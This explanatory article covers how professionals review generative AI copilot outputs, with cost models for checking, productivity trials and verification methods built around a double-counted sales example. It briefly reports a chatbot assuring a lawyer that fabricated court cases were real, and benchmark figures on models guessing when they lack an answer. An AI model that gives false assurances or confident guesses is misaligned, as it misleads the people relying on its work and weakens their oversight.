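# Human review and correction of generative AI copilot outputs in professional work

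## What reviewing AI-generated work involves

Reviewing AI-generated work means examining what a generative AI system has produced, such as a block of code, a clinical note or a market analysis, and deciding whether to accept, repair or reject it. The practice spread through professional work after 2021 along with *copilots*, systems in which a person works interactively with generative AI on a task. Some copilots finish a line of code as the programmer types. Others, called *agents*, carry out many steps by themselves, using tools such as a web browser, before they return a result. A copilot's *output* is whatever it returns for one request.

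*ColDeco* (2023), a paper on a tool for inspecting spreadsheet columns generated by a copilot, uses an example table with people's first, middle and last names in separate columns. A user asks the copilot for a new column, "Abbreviation", containing the first letter of each part of the name, and the copilot writes a short program to fill it. The program correctly gives AMT for Alan Mathison Turing. But as Microsoft explains in its account of the example, the program fails on rows with no middle name, leaving a missing value where the user presumably wanted two letters.

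The request didn't mention missing middle names, but the user still wanted the column to work for everybody. That unstated wish was part of the *intent*, which is what the user wants the output to achieve, whether or not the prompt states it.

### The cycle of prompt, response and audit

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) uses the initials example to illustrate a three-step cycle that describes how people work with copilots in general. The user starts with an intent and writes a prompt. The copilot generates a response, possibly using outside tools, and often attaches a warning that the response may contain errors. The user then compares the response with the intent and either accepts it or repeats the cycle. The paper calls this last step an audit, but *review* is the safer word because "audit" can also mean testing an AI system's general behaviour over many cases, rather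 than examining a single output.

A review can end in three findings. If the output is satisfactory, the cycle stops. (It also stops if the user looks at the first five rows, all of which happen to have middle names, and wrongly concludes that the output is satisfactory.)

If the output contains a mistake, the user can *repair* it by changing it until it is fit for use. In the spreadsheet, the user might edit the formula by hand or send another prompt asking for two initials wherever the middle name is blank.

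The remaining possibility is that the user's intent was mistaken. Suppose the user planned to label shifts on a rota with these initials, then notices that two people share them. The program followed the request correctly, but the user needed something else. In a workshop version of the paper, Gordon and colleagues give the example of someone who requests a "polite" email, stops at the word "demand" in the draft, decides that the word is acceptable, and realises that they had wanted "formal" instead. Gordon and colleagues set this finding aside because they consider refining an intent a broad problem with many solutions unrelated to checking. That is reasonable for people designing checking tools, but professionals can't set it aside so easily, since they or their clients often realise what the job really was when they see a first draft.

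### Kinds of mistake

A *mistake* is any part of an output that does not match the user's intent, which includes more than factual errors. Gordon and colleagues point out that "Cairo is the capital of Egypt" is a mistake if the question was about Eritrea. Bias is harder to classify. If someone asks for a summary of documents about affirmative action and the summary leans against one group, that bias is a mistake if the user wanted a balanced account. It may not be a mistake if the documents lean that way and the user wanted to know what they contain.

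The best-known mistakes are false statements. In 2023 a lawyer submitted a court brief written with help from ChatGPT. It cited cases, rulings and quotations that did not exist. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and was told that they were. The judge imposed a fine.

Omissions are harder to see because every sentence in the output may be true. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 14 points below its predecessor on one test of coding agents. According to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a report by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the new model was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers.

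Faulty reasoning is the usual worry in data analysis. Gordon and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an early tool that wrote and ran analysis code, earned 104 of 116 marks on a data science exam. They also quote a user who found logical mistakes in its work "that only an expert could have caught." The initials program also has faulty logic, because it works only if everyone has a middle name.

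A copilot can also misread the intent. Gordon and colleagues describe a request for average monthly sales, for which the generated code divides the sales column by 12. If each row holds a year's total, that is correct. If each row holds a quarter's total, the code runs without complaint and every figure is wrong. Better models have not put an end to misreadings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and saw it solve some that no public model had solved before, yet the model still occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has a blunter complaint about a later OpenAI model: Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and struggles with what the user wanted done. (That is an impression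 from use and from other people's reactions, not a measurement.)

Finally, the work can be correct but address the wrong problem. METR found that Mythos 5, on an open-ended research task, chose poorly among the possible measures of success. An agent that does this can correctly calculate a figure that nobody needed. The line between this and a misread instruction is blurry, but the distinction matters in review. A reviewer who verifies each statement and reruns each calculation will find nothing wrong, and can find the problem only by comparing the work with its original purpose.

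### How it differs from checking a colleague's work

Much of the skill professionals use to check each other's work carries over to AI output, but some of it doesn't. Gordon and colleagues note that people who check a colleague's summary rely on their sense of whether the author means well and which faults are typical when people write summaries. For example, an analyst who wants a project approved may inflate the revenue forecast, so an experienced reviewer checks the forecast first. Errors in AI output have no motive behind them, so this way of guessing where to look no longer helps.

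A colleague who is out of their depth often writes a thin or evasive paragraph where the problem is, which helps a reviewer find it. Generated text tends to read equally well throughout, so reviewers lose this clue as well. *Controlling Context* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three sentences about who became king of Holland, and in which year. All three are grammatical and plausible, and someone who doesn't know the period can't tell which is true (Louis Bonaparte, in 1806).

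Users must also work out alone whether a wrong output came from an unclear prompt or from the copilot's failure to carry it out. Copilots invite users to phrase requests as they would to a colleague, but a colleague who misreads a request helps sort out the misunderstanding and shares responsibility for it.

How much these differences matter depends on the workplace. Moss and colleagues interviewed 17 people at a large chip design company, where engineers routinely verify everything. Inaccuracy was a secondary concern for them. They had more trouble getting a general-purpose tool to fit the context of their project, so they prompted again, edited the output or went back to other tools. The researchers sought out intensive users, so their sample was unlikely to include engineers who had given up on the tools. Still, the study suggests that in a field with strong checking habits, false statements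 may be less of a burden than outputs that don't fit the project.

The error patterns also shift as models change. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. If he is right, a reviewer who learned in 2023 to check for invented references now needs to check for other problems as well.

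### Which tasks need more review

Gordon and colleagues propose a set of dimensions along which the need for review varies. The main ones appear below, mostly with their examples.

| Dimension | One end of the range | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of detection | An image that is right or wrong at a glance | Several hundred lines of Python that analyse data |
| Cost of error | A formula in an exploratory analysis that nothing else uses | The same formula behind a critical business decision |
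| Frequency of review | A light check of every passing suggestion | A thorough check at a milestone, such as a finished document |
| Definition of a correct answer | A budget total, with a single right value | A slide design, which is a matter of taste |
| Expertise of the user | A professional programmer reading code | A user who cannot read code |
| Scale | One short output | More content than one person can read |

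The dimensions interact. The missing initials are obvious in a table of twelve names, but in a table of 20,000 they may be far below the rows anyone scrolls to. The mistake does little harm if the column is for name badges, but considerable harm if another system uses it to match payroll records.

Expertise has an especially strong effect on how easily reviewers can detect errors. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) examines marketing and sales staff who ask an AI system to analyse data. The system writes and runs code, then explains its approach and results in ordinary language. Because these users see only the explanation, they have to detect a flawed analysis from a description of it, whereas a programmer could open the code and find the bad line.

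The list came out of a one-day workshop at Microsoft, and Gordon and colleagues call it preliminary. It works well as a set of questions to ask about a task, but it doesn't provide weights, so readers can't use it to decide how much checking a serious but easily spotted mistake needs compared with a minor, hidden one.

### From a completed line to a day's work

The biggest change has been in the amount of output to review. When GitHub released Copilot in mid-2021, programmers typically reviewed one or a few lines of code at a time, which they could read before accepting. By 2023, tools such as Code Interpreter were writing and running whole analyses.

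METR tracks the growth since then with a measure called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. At 80% reliability, it was only 25 minutes. An agent that can sometimes complete a two-hour task may therefore be dependable only for much shorter ones, and a reviewer who receives work at the 50% horizon can expect about half of it to fail.

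The time horizon has lengthened quickly, doubling every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Four doublings from GPT-5's figure would give about 36 hours by the end of 2026. This extrapolation rests on software tasks, but developers now describe work on at least that scale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

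Reviewing an agent's finished report is a larger task than reviewing a suggested line, and a different kind of task. A reviewer can review a suggested line just by reading it. But a report depends on many earlier decisions, such as which records to drop or which of two conflicting files to trust, and most of them may not be visible in the report itself.

### How often strong models still err

One might hope that better models would make review unnecessary. The figures from late 2026 don't support that yet.

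Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions and measures how often they guess instead of declining when they lack the right answer. In November 2026, at maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%. Rates vary widely between developers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to about half with GPT-6 Astra, but rose again with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

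These percentages cover only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest, so it gave a wrong answer to just under 5% of the whole set. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies that the test allows no tools, whereas a copilot at work can often look things up. Other tests give very different numbers. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra that the post put the model's hallucination rate at 4.2% and, within about three hours, at 2%. Still, the Artificial Analysis figures show that several leading models, when they lack an answer, supply one anyway about half the time, and a reader can't count on the wording to reveal when this happens.

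Longer outputs are more likely to need correction because they have more places to go wrong. In the GDP.pdf benchmark, models complete tasks based on long professional documents and get credit only if an answer meets every criterion set by experts. The best model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, did this on 33.2% of tasks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The benchmark has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, or roughly 13 per task. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each criterion independently, it would meet all 13 only about a third of the time (0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34). Real errors are surely not independent, but this rough calculation shows how outputs can be almost entirely correct and still need repair in most cases.

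Tests on ordinary office work gave a similar result. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and held them to the standard it applies to people. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, so an Epoch employee who received their work in October would still have had about a third of the requirements left to meet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the successors of both models also fell short of the employee standard. These 11 tasks came from one organisation, so they can't represent work in a hospital or a law firm.

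## Deciding whether and how much to check

A professional can use a copilot's draft unread, review it, or ignore it and do the work by hand. One way to weigh the dimensions that Gordon and colleagues list is to convert them all into minutes of the professional's time and compare the totals for the three options.

### The basic comparison

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI study of how well AI models do professional tasks, use a simple formula for this comparison. Let H be the time the task takes by hand, M the time to prompt the copilot and wait for it, R the time to review the output, and w the chance that the output is usable. Suppose for now that the reviewer recognises every bad output, throws it away and does the whole task by hand. The user then spends M and R every time, plus H whenever the output is bad, so the expected time is

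M + R + (1 − w)H

Working by hand takes time H, so the copilot saves time only if M + R < wH, or equivalently, if w > (M + R)/H.

If a memo takes an hour to write by hand, prompting and waiting take 2 minutes, and review takes 12, a copilot breaks even when 14/60, or about 23%, of its drafts are usable. When half are usable, the expected time per memo falls to 2 + 12 + 30 = 44 minutes, where the 30 is the average time spent writing memos by hand when the draft is unusable. But if the memo cites many sources and review takes 30 minutes, the break-even point rises to 53%. The expected time with the same copilot is then 62 minutes per memo, slightly longer than without it.

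So the ratio of review time to working time matters as much as the copilot's accuracy. An expert who would finish the memo in 25 minutes needs a much more reliable copilot than a colleague who would take an hour, unless the expert also reviews much faster.

M can be smaller than it looks, because someone who does other work while an agent runs loses only the time spent prompting and switching back.

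### Allowing for missed mistakes

Reviewers don't recognise every bad output. Let d be the detection rate, here the chance that the reviewer recognises a bad output as bad, and let L be the cost of a missed mistake, in minutes of cleaning up or an equivalent loss. The expected time becomes

M + R + (1 − w)[dH + (1 − d)L]

In the earlier example of a 12-minute review, w is 0.5. If d is 0.8 and a missed mistake adds 300 minutes, prompting and review still take 14 minutes. Redoing the bad drafts the reviewer catches adds an average of 24 minutes (0.5 × 0.8 × 60), and the bad drafts the reviewer misses add 30 (0.5 × 0.2 × 300). The total is 68 minutes, so using the copilot now loses time. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch about 87% of bad drafts.

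Even an 80% detection rate may be too optimistic. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, reports on a study by researchers from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute in which people checking an AI system's answers on their own caught 36.7% of its errors. At that rate, the memo would take about 120 minutes, twice as long as writing it by hand. The participants were judging facts, bias and unsafe actions, not memos in their own field, so the figure doesn't apply directly here. But very few professionals have measured their own detection rate, and the result depends heavily on it.

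Using the draft unread costs M + (1 − w)L. The table compares all three choices for different values of L, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Cost of a missed mistake | Use unread | Review for 12 minutes | Work by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 12 minutes | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 100 minutes | 52 minutes | 48 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 300 minutes | 152 minutes | 68 minutes | 60 minutes |

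With these numbers, using the draft unread takes the least time on average if a missed mistake wastes less than 90 minutes. Plenty of work is like this, such as a summary that only the user will read. Between 90 and 220 minutes, reviewing the draft takes the least time. Above 220 minutes, the user should write the memo by hand, because a review that misses one bad draft in five isn't reliable enough when mistakes are that serious. This is less intuitive, since people usually treat the risk of a serious mistake as a reason to review carefully.

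This last result depends heavily on two assumptions, though. The first is that memos written by hand are perfect. If they also contain a 300-minute mistake one time in twenty, working by hand averages 75 minutes and using the copilot with review averages 74. The second is that a bad draft is worthless. If the user can repair a typical bad draft in 15 minutes instead of starting again, the 68 minutes fall to 50.

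### How long to keep checking

A longer review catches more, with diminishing returns. Catching a bad draft saves L − H, because the user avoids the cost of the mistake but has to redo the work. Only a fraction 1 − w of drafts are bad in the first place. An extra minute of review therefore pays for itself as long as it raises the detection rate by more than

1 / [(1 − w)(L − H)]

For the memo with a 300-minute mistake, that is 1/(0.5 × 240), or about 0.8 percentage points per minute.

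The best length of review depends on how quickly detection improves with time. Suppose 12 minutes of review catch 80% of bad drafts and each further 12 minutes catch 80% of those that remain. A reviewer who has to set the review time in advance should then spend about 21 minutes. This catches 94% of bad drafts and reduces the expected time from 68 minutes to 60, so even the best review length only matches the time the work would take without the copilot.

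Now suppose the copilot improves and 90% of its drafts are usable. The best review shrinks to about 9 minutes and catches only 69% of the bad drafts, and the expected time drops to 24 minutes. But the chance that a bad memo gets through is about 3% in both cases (0.5 × 0.06 before, 0.1 × 0.31 after). A user who minimises their own total time takes the whole benefit of the better copilot as saved time, and the memos' readers see as many mistakes as before. With a different detection curve the two chances might not be equal, but users would still tend to check less as copilots improve.

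In practice nobody knows their detection curve, which is one reason people find it hard to know when to stop checking. Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech, who studies how people work with automated systems, discusses this in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article carried by the Kansas Press Association. People creating something generally know when it is done, or at least good enough, but reviewers have no equivalent signal because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take.

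A review that finds no problems doesn't prove that a draft is good. Of every 100 memo drafts, the 50 good ones will pass a 12-minute review, but so will 10 of the 50 bad ones. A draft that passes therefore still has a one-in-six chance of being bad. Another 12 minutes without finding a problem would reduce this to about 4%. Each further round that finds nothing reduces it again, but never to zero.

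Feigh uses the term *verification burden* for the time and mental energy people spend working out whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. She connects it to a problem the cognitive engineer David Woods described in 1985, in which automation takes over practical authority for a task while a human remains responsible for the result. Deciding what to check and when to stop is the cognitive part of the burden. There is also a burden of time, because finding an error starts another round of correcting and rechecking. The formula above counts review only once.

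Part of the burden of checking is motivational and hard to measure in minutes. Writing produces visible progress, but an hour of review may reveal only that nothing was wrong. If the copilot is usually right, checking starts to feel unproductive and people may gradually become less vigilant. Feigh also notes that people already weigh benefits and downsides when they decide whether to check, but the downsides they weigh are those they face themselves. If a missed mistake harms a client or colleague instead, the harm looks small to the reviewer, so a decision that is sensible for the reviewer can be bad for everyone else.

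### Estimates from professional tasks

In GDPval, experts from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their real work, along with their own finished versions. Other experts in the same occupation then compared AI and human versions without being told which was which. For the 220 tasks in the public subset, Patwardhan and colleagues report an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes for review.

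OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its versions in roughly 4.5 minutes, about 90 times as fast as the experts, and beat the human version 39% of the time. With these numbers, the basic formula gives an expected time of about 360 minutes, so the 90-fold speedup shrinks to 1.12-fold once someone has to review the work and redo the failures. A model had to win about 28% of comparisons to break even. GPT-4o, an older model, won only 12.5% and would have slowed the experts to 0.87 times their normal speed, while o4-mini, at 29.1%, just about broke even.

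Patwardhan and colleagues also consider a user who keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough. Each attempt takes M + R and succeeds with probability w, so the average time is (M + R)/w. Compared with trying once, this approach is faster with GPT-5, at 1.39 times the normal speed, but much slower with GPT-4o, at 0.46 times. That makes sense, because the break-even point for trying again is the same as for trying once. The researchers think the estimate understates the models' speed, since users learn from each failure and write better prompts. It could also overstate it, because it applies the average success rate to every task. If a model can't do some tasks, the user may spend several 109-minute reviews finding out.

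These figures are projections, since nobody in the study reviewed an AI version and then redid the work. Software logged the review times, but the experts reported how long the tasks took them, and other experts checked those times.

The standard was also demanding, because an output counted as a success only if it beat the expert's version, and professionals often accept work that is merely good enough. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only those count as unusable, w rises to roughly 82% and the expected time falls to about 185 minutes, less than half the time by hand.

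However, Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. About 3% of the failures were catastrophic, or slightly under 2% of all outputs. If reviewers missed one in five of these mistakes, and each missed mistake did harm equivalent to around 200 hours of work on average, the harm would cancel GPT-5's 44-minute saving per task. That much harm would be high for a mistake in a slide deck but not for a wrong diagnosis.

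Models have improved considerably since GPT-5, but review time still limits how much they can speed up work. If people keep spending 109 minutes reviewing each output, even a model that never failed would make them only about 3.6 times as fast. To go beyond that, they have to review faster or skip some reviews.

### Trials with software developers

Small, self-contained programming tasks have produced some of the clearest gains. In a controlled experiment by Peng and colleagues, developers using GitHub Copilot built a simple web server 55.8% faster than developers without it. The developers could see the automatic tests that the server had to pass, so R was close to zero. Another controlled trial found a 21% speedup. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) observed 22 professional developers at SAP over four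 days. In their controlled sessions, inline code suggestions and chat answers each improved efficiency, but combining them within one task reduced the benefit.

Studies of everyday programming have reported increases of 14% to 51% in output, measured in lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests, according to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). These counts can rise even when developers get no more work done, for instance if AI writes wordier code or developers split their changes into smaller pieces.

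Becker and colleagues at METR designed a trial to avoid this problem. Sixteen experienced developers of large open-source projects listed 246 real tasks before the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The cost model helps explain the slowdown. These developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so H was small, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues stress that developers working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code might well see a large speedup.

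It is less clear how much of the slowdown came from review. In *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey attributes it largely to prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Screen recordings show that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. On a task that would take 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that is about 11 minutes of review and 5 of waiting. This is sizeable next to the 19 extra minutes, but the developers also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, so one can't attribute the delay to review alone.

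The result is also out of date. METR (2026), in a February follow-up, reported on a second trial that began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers returned from the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI. For 47 new recruits the reduction was 4%. Both confidence intervals include zero. (*Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of the research, describes the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged, but METR's own figures show it moving from a slowdown to a speedup.)

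METR thinks the real speedup is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The study therefore probably missed the developers and tasks that would gain the most from AI. Time had also become harder to measure, because developers would work on something unrelated while an agent ran. METR calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025.

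Records from companies' software tools cover far more people, but without random assignment. *Vibe Coding* cites a panel of 22,000 developers tracked by the analytics firm Faros AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. The colleagues who receive the pull requests do part of that reviewing.

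### What workers report

Before METR's first trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually made them slower. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged the difference AI made. Estimating that difference requires comparing the time a task took with the time it would have taken without AI, which they never observed. Participants in the web server experiment made the opposite error and underestimated how much time Copilot had saved them.

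Surveys of time saved ask respondents to make this kind of comparison, so their results call for caution. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the consulting firm BCG, 52% of regular AI users said they saved at least eight hours a week. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, compared with 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, probably because they knew about the earlier trial. Still, the surveys suggest that many people find copilots worth using, even after roughly accounting for the effort of checking them.

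A few surveys ask about that effort directly. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who mostly work on computers. On average, these workers said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, and that they spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable. The 6.4 hours cover more than review:

| Activity | Hours per week |
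|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 |
| Supervising its outputs | 2.2 |
| Debugging | 1.7 |
| Other work, such as cleanup and switching tools | 0.2 |

Subtracting 6.4 from 11 leaves 4.6 hours, which could understate the net saving if some respondents had already allowed for the extra work when they estimated the 11 hours. The publisher also has a commercial interest in the subject. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), the press release for the index, attributes lost time to missing context and promotes the company's software for connecting AI to company data.

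Other surveys define their categories differently. Quinn's *AI Burnout Costing UK Firms £29 Billion A Year* reports on a survey of 1,000 British decision-makers commissioned by the AI company UnlikelyAI. They estimated that their staff spent 2 hours 30 minutes a week verifying or redoing AI output and 2 hours 41 minutes using AI tools. Because these are employers' estimates of their staff's time, they are weaker evidence than workers' reports about their own.

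Time spent checking is not necessarily wasted. Hinds and colleagues found that workers who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time making AI usable, compared with 33% for those who gained little. The extra checking may have improved their work, or they may have used AI for harder tasks that needed more checking.

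## Methods for finding mistakes

How many mistakes a longer review catches depends on how the reviewer spends the time. A reviewer might reread a sales analysis for ten extra minutes and find nothing, then spend one minute counting the rows of data behind it and discover that the main figure is wrong. The seven methods below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, though the effort each one takes varies a lot between tasks.

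Suppose a sales manager asks a copilot for March revenue from shipped orders, split by region, to find out which region sold the most. The company keeps its orders in one file and its parcels in another, with one row per parcel. To find out which orders have shipped, the copilot *joins* the two files, matching rows that share an order number. Order 103 went out in two parcels, so it appears twice in the joined data, and the copilot counts its revenue twice.

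| Order | Region | Amount | Parcels | Amount the copilot counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | North | $500 | 1 | $500 |
| 102 | North | $300 | 1 | $300 |
| 103 | South | $400 | 2 | $800 |
| 104 | South | $200 | 1 | $200 |
| 105 | North | $100 | 1 | $100 |
| Total | | $1,500 | 6 | $1,900 |

The copilot's total is 27% too high. Its answer about the regions is also wrong, because it shows South ahead with $1,000 to North's $900, when North is actually ahead with $900 to South's $600. The manager sees only these totals and a few sentences of explanation, and a real file would hold thousands of orders.

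### Reading for plausibility

The easiest method is to read the output and ask whether it could be true. A reader can spot impossible values, contradictions and conflicts with what they already know. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals check analyses that Code Interpreter had written. One thought 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot" and looked at the steps behind the number. Another noticed *Jurassic World* in a list that was supposed to contain only Bollywood films.

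Both needed an expectation that didn't come from the copilot. A manager who knows that North has outsold South every month for two years would question the regional figures in the example. A newly hired manager probably wouldn't, since $1,900 is an ordinary number. Even the average order value looks fine, at $317 instead of $300, because the extra row inflates both the revenue and the number of orders.

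This method is weakest in fields people don't know, which is where they most want help. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), a study of university students, describes one who accepted a wrong answer about an unfamiliar area of tax law and later concluded that judging such answers takes knowledge of the field. Gu and colleagues recommend that analysts make their expectations explicit. It makes sense to do this before looking at the result, because almost any figure can seem reasonable once they have seen it.

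### Comparing the output with the request

The reviewer can also break the request into parts and look for each part in the output. This finds omissions and misread instructions, even in work that reads well. In one task that Gu and colleagues used, the question was how many items bought in November had been returned. The person asking wanted the number of different products, but Code Interpreter counted units. In another task, the question was which time of day had the cheapest flights. Code Interpreter found the lowest single fare instead of comparing average fares. One participant worked out the necessary steps independently, compared them with the copilot's and noticed that the average was missing.

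This comparison doesn't catch the duplicated order. The manager asked for March, shipped orders, revenue, a regional split and a winner. The analysis contains all five, but the comparison doesn't check whether the figures are correct.

The manager could have made the mistake easier to find by also asking for the number of orders. The copilot would probably have counted the joined rows and answered six, and anyone with the order list could see that there were five.

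Comparing the output with the request requires no data and little technical skill, but the reviewer has to know what they wanted. For example, a manager who has never decided whether revenue includes sales tax won't be able to tell from the comparison that the copilot chose the wrong definition.

### Tracing claims and figures to their sources

Tracing means following a claim back to the document, record or calculation it came from. It is the standard way to find invented references, misquotations and figures copied from the wrong place. It requires access to the sources and often takes a lot of time. In *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), a study of people using generative AI for data analysis, one participant made it a rule to verify everything but admitted that this was "not always possible or feasible."

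For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 workers at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023. When a copilot's references failed, these workers had to trace the work back to real sources before they could send it to a client. Much of their effort went into making the draft defensible, and writing it was rarely the hard part.

Tracing individual entries confirms that each one is genuine, but misses entries that the copilot has counted twice. In the sales example, a manager who looks up rows from the joined data in the orders file will find a match for every row, because both copies of order 103 match a real order for $400. Tracing the total instead reveals the error, because the total is $1,900 in the analysis but $1,500 in the orders file and the accounts.

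Tracing a copilot's output back to its source also misses entries that the copilot has left out. Gu and colleagues gave participants a list of the five top-rated Nivea products in a shop's catalogue. Every product on the list was real, so tracing them back to the catalogue would have found nothing wrong, but the copilot had left out the separate brand name "Nivea Men". Participants found the gap by looking through the original data for products that belonged on the list.

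### Running known and extreme cases

If the output is a formula, a program or a spreadsheet, the reviewer can test it with inputs for which the right answer is obvious. Programmers automate this method as test suites. It finds faulty logic even when the reviewer doesn't understand how the work was done.

Whether a test reveals the mistake depends on its inputs. If the manager sets every order amount to zero, the total is zero and the analysis passes. If they set every amount to $1, the total should be $5 because there are five orders, but it comes out as $6. A made-up file with one order in one parcel also passes, but a file with one order in two parcels fails. The manager would have to think of split orders to try that last test, whereas they can set every amount to $1 without any idea of what might be wrong.

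*Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) concludes that trivial tests of this kind, such as setting all inputs to 0 or 1, can catch certain errors but can't establish that a spreadsheet is accurate. The researchers could verify accuracy quickly because they already had correct spreadsheets for their problems. In practice, people usually build an analytical spreadsheet for a problem that nobody has modelled before. Recurring work is easier to check. The manager could run the same analysis on February, for which the finance department has already settled the revenue, and would find the fault if February had a split order.

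Simply running the work on the real data is a much weaker test. One participant in the *rubber duck* study said that the only way to know whether code is correct is to put it into a programming tool. That would reveal a call to a function that doesn't exist, a mistake another participant had encountered, but the faulty join runs without an error message.

### Recomputing a sample

The reviewer can also redo part of the work from the original data. This finds wrong arithmetic, bad filters and double counting, even when there is no known answer to compare with. If the manager adds up South's orders from the orders file, they get $600 and see that the copilot's figure is wrong. If they check only North, they get $900, as the copilot did, and may wrongly conclude that the whole analysis is sound.

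With individual orders, the chance of finding the fault depends on how common it is. If a share *p* of orders is affected, a random sample of *n* orders includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of the company's orders go out in several parcels, a sample of 30 orders has only about a 45% chance of including one. The manager would need to sample 149 orders to raise that chance to 95%. They would also have to compare each order's amount with what it contributed to the total, because looking up its price would again show nothing wrong. Recomputing a whole subtotal is usually better for finding this kind of mistake, since it covers every row in the group.

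The recomputation also has to be independent. If the manager starts from the joined data, they will add $400, $400 and $200 and confirm the wrong answer. Similarly, a participant in Gu and colleagues' study went through the original data by hand, but used the copilot's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The result matched, so the participant approved an analysis that had counted units instead of products. Another participant doubted a result table, checked it against the copilot's explanation and code, and was reassured even though the answer was wrong.

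Recomputing a figure can't reveal a mistaken premise that the reviewer shares. If a manager and a copilot both include sales tax in revenue when the board wants it excluded, their figures will match.

### Comparing several outputs

A reviewer can check an output without redoing the work by asking for it again, either in a new chat or from another copilot, and looking for differences. Gordon and colleagues describe ChatProtect, a tool that automates this by sampling several answers from a model and testing whether they disagree. This method is good at finding unstable answers, such as a date that the model guesses differently each time. Noticing a difference takes little expertise, but deciding which answer is right takes more.

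If a second copilot adds up the orders file directly, it will return $1,500, and the manager will know that at least one total is wrong. But joining the two files is an obvious way to do this task, so a second copilot could easily make the same mistake.

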